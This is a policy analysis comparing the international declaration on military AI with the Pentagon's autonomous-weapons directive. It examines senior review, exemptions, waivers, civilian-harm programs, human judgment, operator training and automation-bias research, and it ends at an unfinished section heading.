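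Under the 2023 directive, a variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its intended operational environment or targets differ substantially from those in the original approval. That review would require new legal reviews. The rule is written for modified versions, so it is less certain to apply to an unmodified drone. A separate provision requires combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing and approval. If a drone was approved only for deserts, that provision should prevent its use elsewhere, but only if the commander notices the mismatch.

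Measure B does not mention moving a system to a new theater, but its first sentence concerns how states *will use* their AI, so a review that ignores where the system has gone is hard to defend. Reviews can also be harder for countries that import weapons, because their reviewers need to know what data the manufacturer used and where it tested the system, and the manufacturer may not want to disclose either.

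### Using AI to protect civilians

The second sentence of measure B, on using AI to apply the law of war better and protect civilians, has no counterpart in the directive. It suggests that AI could reduce harm from military operations in general. Software might, for example, compare a target list with recent imagery and warn planners that a supposed barracks now has a playground. Steene and Jenks explain that the measure's second sentence concerns protection "in addition to what the law of armed conflict requires".

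It is also the weakest part of the measure, because states are only expected to "consider" such uses. A government could satisfy it with a study it never acts on. The White House likewise acknowledged in its June 2026 memorandum that AI can help "minimize harm to civilians", but none of the memorandum's published orders assigns anyone to work on that.

When the declaration appeared in 2023, the Pentagon was already building a program that could have put the idea into practice. The program followed damaging press reports about botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria, according to a Just Security article. The Pentagon's action plan of August 2022 listed 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. It placed specialist staff at the combatant commands and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them.

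The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. The Pentagon had issued a department-wide policy on civilian harm, revised eight joint doctrine publications and reopened a school for "red teams", whose members challenge planners' assumptions and help to avoid misidentifying targets. A shared data platform for recording incidents was due to come into use on 1 October 2025.

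More than a dozen parts of the Pentagon struggled to hire qualified staff for the program, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for individual actions until December 2024. Then, after February 2025, the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed closing the center or cutting it substantially. The Army also proposed abolishing the action plan and the department-wide policy. In May 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center to exist.

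The Secretary of Defense had not announced a decision on these proposals by April 2026, but much of the program had already stopped. The Army ended funding for the data platform and for red-team instructors, and the steering committee had not met since December 2024. An official at one combatant command told the evaluators that the command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. The center shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026).

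Federal law still requires both the center and a policy on civilian casualties. The DoD Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying with that policy and recommended a plan to meet the legal requirements. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the center and the policy were under review, but did not agree that a compliance plan was needed. The Joint Staff also disputed parts of the report and said the department still met its legal requirements, but the evaluators found that it offered no further evidence.

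The Intercept also reported that the Pentagon was developing an AI assistant to speed up the center's assessments. The second sentence of measure B encourages this kind of use, and a good assistant could help a small staff work through more cases. But far fewer specialists remain to check its output, and the Pentagon has abandoned the database that could have given it consistent records of past incidents.

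## Oversight by senior officials

Under Measure C, states should make sure that senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of military AI with high-consequence applications. This covers the decisions to build a weapon and to give it to troops, which a legal review of the weapon does not settle. The measure's closest American precedent, the directive's senior review, is much more demanding.

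### Who approves a weapon, and when

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, a new autonomous weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and from three before fielding, unless it belongs to one of four exempt groups. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking officer in the US military, take part in both rounds. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first round and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing and upkeep, in the second.

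The directive does not explain this mix of offices, but one advantage is that the officials involved have different concerns. A program office has to deliver a weapon on time and within budget, while the under secretary for policy has more reason to worry about a mistaken strike that causes a diplomatic crisis. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive had a similar mix, with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in place of the vice chairman and the same three officials at both stages.

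Formal development starts fairly late. In the largest programs, it begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a weapon for production. In others, it begins after a preliminary design review, once engineers have matured the technology. Horowitz stressed to reporters in 2023 that the policy does not cover the earlier science and technology phase of laboratory work and field experiments. According to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, even the most advanced autonomous programs, including the Navy's uncrewed ship Sea Hunter, were still in that phase at the time.

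The definition of fielding is stricter and covers any weapon the military makes available for operational use, even if it is officially a prototype. A service that sends 500 experimental drones to the front therefore cannot avoid the second approval by calling the deployment a demonstration.

A working group supports the three officials. Its members come from their offices, the Joint Staff, and the offices of the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, and the director of operational testing. Only government employees and active-duty service members can belong, which excludes contractors. Program offices can ask the group whether a weapon needs a senior review.

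### What the officials must verify

The officials must verify seven points at each stage. Before development they mostly examine designs and plans, and before fielding they look for evidence that those plans worked.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that controls, training and doctrine allow it |
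| Limits on engagements | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | – |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | – |
| Safety and security | The design minimizes failures and their consequences | Protections and a monitoring regime are in place |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests assess performance and show that engineers can quickly correct unintended behavior |
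| Training | – | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine |
| Controls | – | Trained operators can readily understand them |
| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist to follow the ethical principles | Its use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A further legal review is complete |

The 2012 directive listed five points to check before development and six before fielding. The 2023 version added the checks on AI and on risks to non-targets, the geographic limit on engagements, the monitoring regime, and the test of whether a system can be reprogrammed quickly.

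None of these points sets a numerical threshold, such as a maximum rate of mistaken identifications. Testing must meet a "sufficient standard" in light of the harm that an unintended engagement could cause, and training must be "adequate". Two sets of officials could therefore reach different decisions on the same evidence. The procedure's main strength is that three identifiable people must answer each question before a program can continue.

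The AI check also depends on work the Pentagon has not finished. A weapon's AI must be consistent with both the ethical principles and the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 2022 Pentagon plan. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, as Oliverio reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). That total does not show how many of the unfinished efforts affect weapons. The office in charge had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February, and its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI, had kept the office from organizing meetings.

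### Which weapons are exempt

The 2023 directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers, and that engage only materiel (military equipment)
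- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel in order to defend deployed drones or other uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some jammers.

These weapons still go through the Pentagon's ordinary acquisition process, including tests and legal review. The Congressional Research Service says the senior review also covers some semi-autonomous weapons, but that description fits the 2012 text better than the 2023 one.

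A flow chart in the directive turns the exemptions into yes-or-no questions. For example, a new drone that circles over a battlefield and dives on anything its software recognizes as an enemy armored vehicle needs a senior review, because the answer to every question is no. No earlier approval covers it. It is not semi-autonomous, because its operator has chosen a type of vehicle and not particular vehicles or a particular formation. It does not defend a ship, a base or other drones, and it carries explosives, so it is not limited to non-lethal force. If senior officials reject the drone, the chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

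A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is exempt, even though it selects its own targets as the drone does. It qualifies because a sailor watches it and is ready to stop it, the missiles are materiel, the ship has a crew, and the attack leaves little time to react.

Fairly small changes to either weapon can reverse the outcome:

| Variation | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The drone attacks only vehicles that an operator has selected, and has no other mode | No | It is semi-autonomous |
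| The drone can work in either mode | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |
| After approval, engineers retrain the drone to attack supply trucks as well | Yes, if this goes substantially beyond the approval | Its set of targets has changed |
| Nobody can halt the gun once it is on | Yes | The exemption requires supervision |
| The gun defends an uncrewed vessel, with a remote supervisor | No | A separate exemption covers it |
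| The gun can also select swimmers as targets | Yes | People are not materiel |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels, unlike the one for crewed ships, does not require a time-critical or overwhelming attack. A supervised gun on an uncrewed patrol boat could therefore select and fire on approaching speedboats without a senior review, even if they came slowly enough for a person to judge each one. The speedboats would presumably count as materiel despite the people aboard. The 2012 directive had no exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Its exemption for crewed platforms allowed supervised weapons to select any target except humans, which also left it unclear whether they could select a crewed boat.

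The 2023 directive also changed the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Under the 2012 version, such a weapon on an uncrewed platform had to be designed so that it would not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 version drops that condition and denies the exemption to any weapon with an intended autonomous mode. Both versions would deny the exemption to a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact, but only the 2012 version clearly denies it to a drone that might do so because of careless design.

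The 2023 directive calls for acquisition rules requiring that a decision to exempt a weapon from senior review be documented before formal development and again before fielding. It does not specify who makes the decision or require the program to send the record to the senior reviewers. A program manager with a tight schedule has an incentive to describe a drone as semi-autonomous, and the three officials might never learn that the classification was debatable.

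### Waivers

The deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver used to exclude legal reviews, but the 2023 directive omits that exception. Read alone, the directive suggests that the Pentagon could field an autonomous weapon that no lawyer had examined.

Other rules make that unlikely. The 2023 waiver covers only the requirements of the senior review. The military services must still conduct legal reviews of the autonomous weapons they buy or modify, under a separate paragraph of the same directive and under the Pentagon's directives on acquisition and the law of war. The waiver can remove the requirement for a preliminary legal review before formal development, as well as the senior officials' check that the lawyers have finished. The directive's rules on design and testing also remain in force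 during a waiver, but the three officials no longer have to verify compliance.

An army under attack by a new type of drone may need a countermeasure within weeks, so some kind of waiver is reasonable. But neither version of the directive limits how long a waiver lasts or requires a senior review after the emergency. Human Rights Watch criticized the 2023 update for keeping waivers at all.

In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* shows that the notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The rule also applies to "any successor directive", so the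 Pentagon cannot avoid it by reissuing its policy. But it does not delay the weapon, which could be in combat before Congress hears of the waiver.

### How often the Pentagon has used the review

The public record does not show how many weapons have gone through senior review. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, asked about this at a Pentagon briefing for campaigners on 30 January 2023. Officials replied that they could not comment on specific weapons, according to Breaking Defense (2023), which contrasted this reply with a much clearer Pentagon statement in 2019. The Pentagon had also not answered the publication's renewed questions.

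The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Congress now receives more information than the public does. The defense act for fiscal year 2025 requires the secretary of defense to report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons. The 2026 act extended those reports to cover legal reviews.

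This silence makes the procedure hard to evaluate. The officials may have reviewed several weapons in secret and rejected some, in which case the review would be a working safeguard that other governments could copy with some confidence. Or they may have had very little to review, because programs stayed in the experimental phase or developers designed weapons to fit the exemptions. The review's criteria would then be largely untested.

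Supporters and critics also disagree about what the review should achieve. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Horowitz presented the 2023 update as a way to ensure "a common understanding" of the policy inside and outside the Pentagon. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, welcomed the clearer picture of which weapons need closer scrutiny. This clarity helps engineers who want to know whether a project needs approval, but it does little for campaigners who want some weapons banned, because three officials can, if they agree, approve any weapon that the lawyers consider lawful.

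### What measure C keeps and what it drops

Measure C keeps the principle that senior officials should oversee the most dangerous systems, and extends it to high-consequence AI that the directive doesn't cover, such as cyber tools and most targeting software. It has no exemptions or waivers, so it applies to the ship's gun if the gun counts as AI and its use counts as high-consequence.

The biggest loss in measure C is the directive's requirement that officials approve a weapon, which gives them the power to reject it. Under measure C, officials only have to oversee the weapon, and one who receives a briefing every six months arguably does so without ever having to make a decision about the program.

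Measure C does not name any officials, which is understandable in an international text, since few other countries have the same posts as the United States. It also doesn't require the overseers to be independent of the people buying the weapons. In mid-2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, as Williams reports in *Under new management* (2026). A government with a similar post could present its manager as the senior official the measure calls for, even if that person's main task was to buy drones quickly.

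The measure refers to both development and deployment, but does not require a separate decision at each stage. It also omits the criteria, which other countries could have adopted more easily than the list of officials. Any defense ministry could ask whether a weapon stops when it leaves its assigned area, or whether anyone has tested it against an enemy trying to deceive it. Including such questions would have made the text longer and perhaps harder for some governments to endorse, but it would have given their officials specific points to check.

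Suppose a country imports 200 of the vehicle-hunting drones described above. The deputy defense minister signs the contract after reading a two-page summary from the manufacturer. A critic could argue that this is not "effective" oversight. The government could answer that a senior official considered and approved the purchase, and nothing in measure C would settle the argument. The same purchase would fail the directive's criteria because it lacks realistic test results, among other things.

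The declaration also leaves "high-consequence" undefined. Most governments would probably apply it to a missile that selects its own targets and not to payroll software. Less clear cases include a model that decides which wounded soldiers to evacuate first, or one that schedules maintenance for nuclear submarines. Steene and Jenks's principle that care should increase with the stakes helps determine how much oversight a system needs, but not how high the stakes must be before senior officials have to be involved, which each state decides for itself.

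A small drafting problem makes the threshold less certain even for weapons. Measure C covers high-consequence applications "including, but not limited to, such weapon systems", but no earlier passage mentions weapon systems that "such" could refer to. If the phrase means weapons that use AI, all of them count as high-consequence. If it means only weapons with high-consequence applications, a state could decide that a particular weapon, such as a short-range jammer, does not qualify. "Such" may be left over from an earlier draft. The first reading fits "including" better, because that word normally introduces examples of a category.

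Measure C covers development and deployment but not use, although the declaration as a whole covers all three. This follows the Pentagon's model fairly closely, because the Pentagon's senior review also ends with the decision to field a weapon. Even after fielding, though, the directive forbids combatant commanders to modify an exempt weapon, or use it outside its exemption, without going through the senior approval process. Measure C has no such rule, so if a software update let a deployed drone choose its own targets, a state could treat the update as new development that needs oversight or as routine maintenance that does not.

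### The update ordered in June 2026

The 2023 directive could have stayed in force for up to 10 years, but the White House memorandum of June 2026 required an update by 3 September. No new version appears to be public. The Pentagon could have revised the directive without publishing it. A law from fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, but that notice does not have to be public. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version available for comparison with the declaration.

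The memorandum's order does not mention the senior review, and its general policy could support making the review stricter or looser. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The review could easily be considered one of these barriers, because it requires three senior officials to agree, twice. But the memorandum also promises "rigorous oversight", calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring AI is used lawfully.

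The yearly reviews that the memorandum also requires would help the policy keep up with the technology. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be outdated six months after adoption. But yearly reviews could create a problem for weapons that take years to build. A drone might pass its first senior review under one set of criteria and reach the second under another, so the Pentagon would need a rule for programs already under way.

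In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, as Vincent reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Planners want the command to have acquisition powers like those of a military service. According to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

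The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the Pentagon's agencies and field activities to submit weapons for senior review. An Autonomous Warfare Command that bought its own drones would not be on that list, although its weapons would still need approval. An updated directive could fix this by adding the command.

Hegseth is also trying to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Many of those weapons would not need a senior review anyway. For example, an operator-supervised gun that protects a base from a drone swarm fits the existing exemption well.

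### Proposals in Congress

The senior review exists only as Pentagon policy. The notification laws make changes and waivers more visible to Congress, but they do not require the Pentagon to keep the review.

The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. According to NOTUS, it would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the New York Democrat behind some of the provisions, argued that current law was not keeping up with AI. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it in June.

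These provisions concern testing and reporting rather than the three officials' approval. They could still strengthen the review, because the deputy secretary can waive a Pentagon policy but cannot waive a statute unless Congress allows it. Incident reports would also give lawmakers evidence they lack about whether approved weapons behave as the reviewers expected.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect continued testing, since commanders don't want drones that miss or attack their own troops. It is less reassuring about civilians, whom a weapon can endanger even when it works exactly as its buyers intended. The 2023 review includes a separate check for risks to non-targets, but none of the Senate provisions that NOTUS describes would make that check a legal requirement.

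## Human judgment, care and training

The declaration omits the Pentagon's central rule on autonomous weapons, which is that their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". None of the ten measures uses that phrase or mentions the use of force. The nearest substitutes are the preamble's line about the chain of command, "appropriate care" in Measure E and "context-informed judgments" in Measure G.

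### What the Pentagon's formula means

The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". In an August 2018 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can vary with the weapon and the type of warfare, and even between functions of the same weapon.

A person can exercise this judgment well before an attack. Suppose intelligence indicates that only enemy warships are in a certain stretch of sea, and a commander sends an anti-ship drone to search it for two hours. Nobody sees the ship that the drone strikes, but the commander has decided where, when and against what to use force. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive allows for this. Before formal development, senior reviewers check that the design permits human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes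 for the weapon", which includes decisions made during planning.

The formula is therefore looser than requiring a "human in the loop", who must approve each engagement. It can also be stricter, since an operator who approves every suggestion within two seconds is in the loop but exercises very little judgment. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can attack without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. The anti-ship drone has neither, and the 2023 directive uses neither phrase.

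Many campaigners and governments want the phrase "meaningful human control" in a treaty. The British advocacy group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, popularized it from 2013. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes broke it down into predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with the possibility of intervention, and accountability. The United States objects that a focus on control obscures the real issue, which is whether a weapon does what its commander intends. Some automatic functions, such as terminal guidance, make a weapon more likely to do so.

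The two positions overlap in practice. The directive requires weapons to keep to an intended time and area, a limit that supporters of meaningful human control generally want too. But those supporters usually see control as a minimum standard that would rule out some weapons, while the "appropriate" judgment standard doesn't rule out any type of weapon in advance.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for something close to a human in the loop, at least in ground combat. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorized them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him. He would still leave the lethal decision to a person, because a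 soldier on a city street has to use context to infer intent, for example to judge whether a child crouching by the road is playing or planting a bomb.

His story shows that human judgment can fail even with good information and elite troops. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own, and he wants to preserve that sense of personal responsibility.

### How the formula disappeared

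The February 2023 version of the declaration still contained part of the formula. The forerunner of Measure E called for "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", as Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* shows. Nextgov's *State Department Proposes International Principles for Responsible Military AI* (2023) described human judgment and a formal chain of command as two pillars of the text. The drafters had already dropped "over the use of force", so the remaining phrase applied to all military AI.

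By November they had removed the rest, along with a separate practice under which states should keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use.

| Text | Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2023 directives | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Responsible principle, 2020 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Pentagon personnel and all Pentagon AI |
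| February 2023 version | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Relevant personnel and all military AI |
| Measure E, November 2023 | "appropriate care" | Relevant personnel and all military AI |
| Measure G, November 2023 | "appropriate context-informed judgments" | People who use military AI or approve its use |

The drafters deleted the reference to human judgment and put little in its place. The chain of command and "context-informed judgments" were already in the February 2023 version, so neither is a replacement. The drafters did add "appropriate" before "context-informed judgments" in Measure G, along with the aim of mitigating automation bias.

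### Does the omission matter?

The best defense of the omission is the declaration's breadth. Most military AI, such as payroll, maintenance and recruitment software, does not apply force, so a rule about judgment over the use of force would not apply to it. Steene and Jenks do not explain the deletion.

The declaration's broad scope explains why the drafters left out "over the use of force", but not why they left out human judgment, since the Pentagon's "responsible" principle applies "judgment and care" to all of its AI, including payroll systems.

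The drafters could also have given weapons their own clause. Measure I has a separate sentence for AI that keeps learning, although most military AI does not, and measures C and E both mention weapon systems. One more sentence in Measure E could have repeated the directive's formula for weapons without affecting other systems. Some governments might then have refused to endorse the declaration, perhaps because they preferred "meaningful human control" or wanted no such language at all, but deleting the formula still had a drawback.

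The main loss is the directive's requirement that a weapon's design allow enough human judgment, which no measure in the declaration directly addresses. Measures E and G concern only how people behave and what they know. A coastal defense system, for example, might give its operator four seconds to veto an attack on an approaching boat. Even a careful, thoroughly trained operator may be unable to tell a smuggler from an attacker in that time. Under the directive, officials would have to ask whether the design allows enough judgment, either in those four seconds or in the earlier decision to switch the system on.

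Under the preamble's call for accountability within "a responsible human chain of command and control," a government should know which commander is accountable for the coastal system. This does not fill the gap, because a commander can be accountable for an attack that nobody had a real chance to assess.

On the other hand, "appropriate" is so flexible that a government determined to field the system could probably have called four seconds appropriate. The law of war still requires people to judge distinction and proportionality. The omission therefore changes little for the United States, which has its directive, or for other states with detailed policies. It matters more for an endorsing state that has no such policy and uses the declaration as a checklist for its first autonomous weapon.

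### Measure E: appropriate care

Measure E combines two Pentagon rules. The phrase "appropriate care" comes from the directive, which since 2012 has applied it to anyone who authorizes or directs the use of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, or operates one. The phrase "development, deployment, and use" matches the Pentagon's "responsible" principle.

Measure E covers more people than the directive's paragraph on the duty of care. It can apply to an engineer who labels training images, who has no such duty under that paragraph, as well as to the officer who fires the weapon. Steene and Jenks note that the "relevant" personnel will differ by system and by stage.

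Measure E is also vaguer than either source. The directive ties care to the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when force is permitted. An investigator can check an operator's conduct against these standards. Measure E has no such list, although Steene and Jenks write that care in armed conflict would "of course" include following the law of war. Under the responsible principle, personnel also remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. Measure E leaves that out, and the preamble's line on the chain of command refers only to military operations. The declaration therefore gives little help in deciding who should be held responsible if, for example, a badly built promotion model ends hundreds of careers.

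To explain what care means for developers, Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI. Under that plan, developers should consider risks from the start of a project and reduce them, "while enabling AI development at the pace the Department needs". The condition about pace is realistic for an army at war, but a program manager under pressure could also use it to justify a shorter safety check as appropriate.

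### Measure G: training

Measure G comes from two training duties in the directive. The 2023 version requires the military services to certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate human judgment and care. The services must also set up and periodically review training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.

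Measure G keeps the idea that people should know a system's capabilities and limitations. It also continues to cover commanders, because it applies to people who "use or approve the use of" military AI. That wording is especially useful for targeting software, where a junior analyst may work with the program while a senior officer sees only its result.

Certification, periodic review and realistic conditions are missing. Without periodic review, a course written for one version of a model could remain in use after engineers have retrained the model. The omission of enemy action also matters, because an analyst who has only seen a classifier work on clean images may not suspect that an adversary has painted a decoy to fool it.

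In May 2023, before the November text appeared, Mallory Stewart, then a US assistant secretary of state, warned the Conference on Disarmament about systems whose users lack "an adequate understanding of the contexts and limitations", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*.

Operators also can't be trained on a system's limitations until someone has identified them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that effective testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations. A government that imports a targeting program without its test results can teach its officers to operate the program but can't teach them when to doubt its output.

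US training policy is still developing. The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop and implement a curriculum on AI for national security. Its subjects include the capabilities and limitations of the most advanced AI, but the memorandum does not mention automation bias.

Neither does the 2023 directive, so Measure G is one of the few places where the declaration is more explicit than the Pentagon policy behind it.

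### The Patriot shoot-downs

The best-known military example involves Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery could not exchange data with the wider air defense network, and the jet's identification signal had apparently failed.

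The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system. Ten days later, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, concluded that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired relatively few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very low error rate could mean a fatal mistake. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which meant changing the software and displays as well as the training.

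Automation bias was only one of several causes. The classification rules, communications and identification equipment also failed. The case is still a warning for Measure G, because the crews had been trained, and their training encouraged them to trust the machine. It also weakens Ramos's view that sensors can distinguish targets fairly easily in the open sky. In the Tornado case, a human in the loop decided to fire based on a wrong label.

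### Evidence from experiments

Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied the problem in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability. They studied civilians and first released the results in 2023, when far fewer people used AI routinely. The study is therefore better evidence of how knowledge and trust can interact than of how much soldiers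 trust AI today.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how a robot's advice affects simulated decisions to kill. They told participants that the robot's advice could be wrong. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. The robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

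The task was designed to make people unsure of themselves, and the participants were not soldiers. An experienced drone crew with a live video feed might resist bad advice more often, but uncertainty and haste are also common in war.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, describes a 2025 randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second.

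Jacob Beck and colleagues studied a more routine task in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated annotations. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People skeptical of AI caught more errors. The stakes were low, but the work resembles that of an analyst who reviews a long list of machine-generated targets. An army that requires a written justification for each rejected target, but none for an accepted one, could make its analysts more likely to accept wrong targets.

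### Does understanding a system prevent over-trust?

Steene and Jenks write that understanding a system's capabilities and limitations "will also mitigate the risk" of automation bias. They cite no evidence for this, and the experiments only partly support it.

General knowledge of AI seems to do little to stop people from trusting it too much. The participants in Holbrook's study knew that the robot could be wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI. The training did not eliminate the doctors' mistakes, though it may well have reduced them, which the trial could not show without an untrained group. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introductory course could make some people more trusting, but their survey measured what people already knew and did not test a course.

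Older research on automation gives a better idea of what kind of training works. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), a flight simulation study with students, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the machine, but no better at noticing problems it had failed to report. Working in pairs reduced neither kind of error. That is discouraging for militaries that rely on a second person to approve a target, at least if both people look at the same screen.

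In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Some were only told that the aid could fail, while others experienced failures during training. The second group checked the aid's advice more thoroughly afterward, although the training did not completely remove the risk of misuse. The sample was small, but the result fits the Patriot case, in which crews had practiced trusting the system much more than doubting it.

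The drafters' claim is most plausible when "understanding" means practice with a particular system's mistakes, but Measure G does not require such practice. An endorsing state could show officers a one-hour presentation on automation bias and report that it had trained them.

Even well-trained people need time to use their training. At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not ensure control as AI does more of the work of identifying targets and leaves people less time to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* (Oliverio, 2026). The US reportedly carried out 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams presumably worked in parallel, and some had probably prepared targets long before, so the average does not measure how long anyone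 spent on a decision. Some Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military responded that its analysts must examine targets independently.

If an analyst has to review 200 suggested targets in an eight-hour shift, each one gets an average of two minutes and 24 seconds. An analyst who has completed a course on the program and can recite its known weaknesses may still have no time to use what the course taught. A government could plausibly claim that this arrangement satisfies Measure G, which sets no limit on workload and does not require a second source of information.

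The army could test the training by inserting known errors into the list during exercises, such as a clinic labeled as a command post, and counting how many the analyst catches. If the analyst approves most of them, more lectures are unlikely to solve the problem. The army might instead have to shorten the list, add analysts or give them imagery that the program has not already interpreted. It should also count the correct suggestions that the analyst rejects, since Measure G's call for "context-informed judgments" also applies to needless distrust. The Declaration leaves the endorsing state to decide how many errors are acceptable and how much time the analyst should spend on each target.

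## Unintended bias and auditable methods

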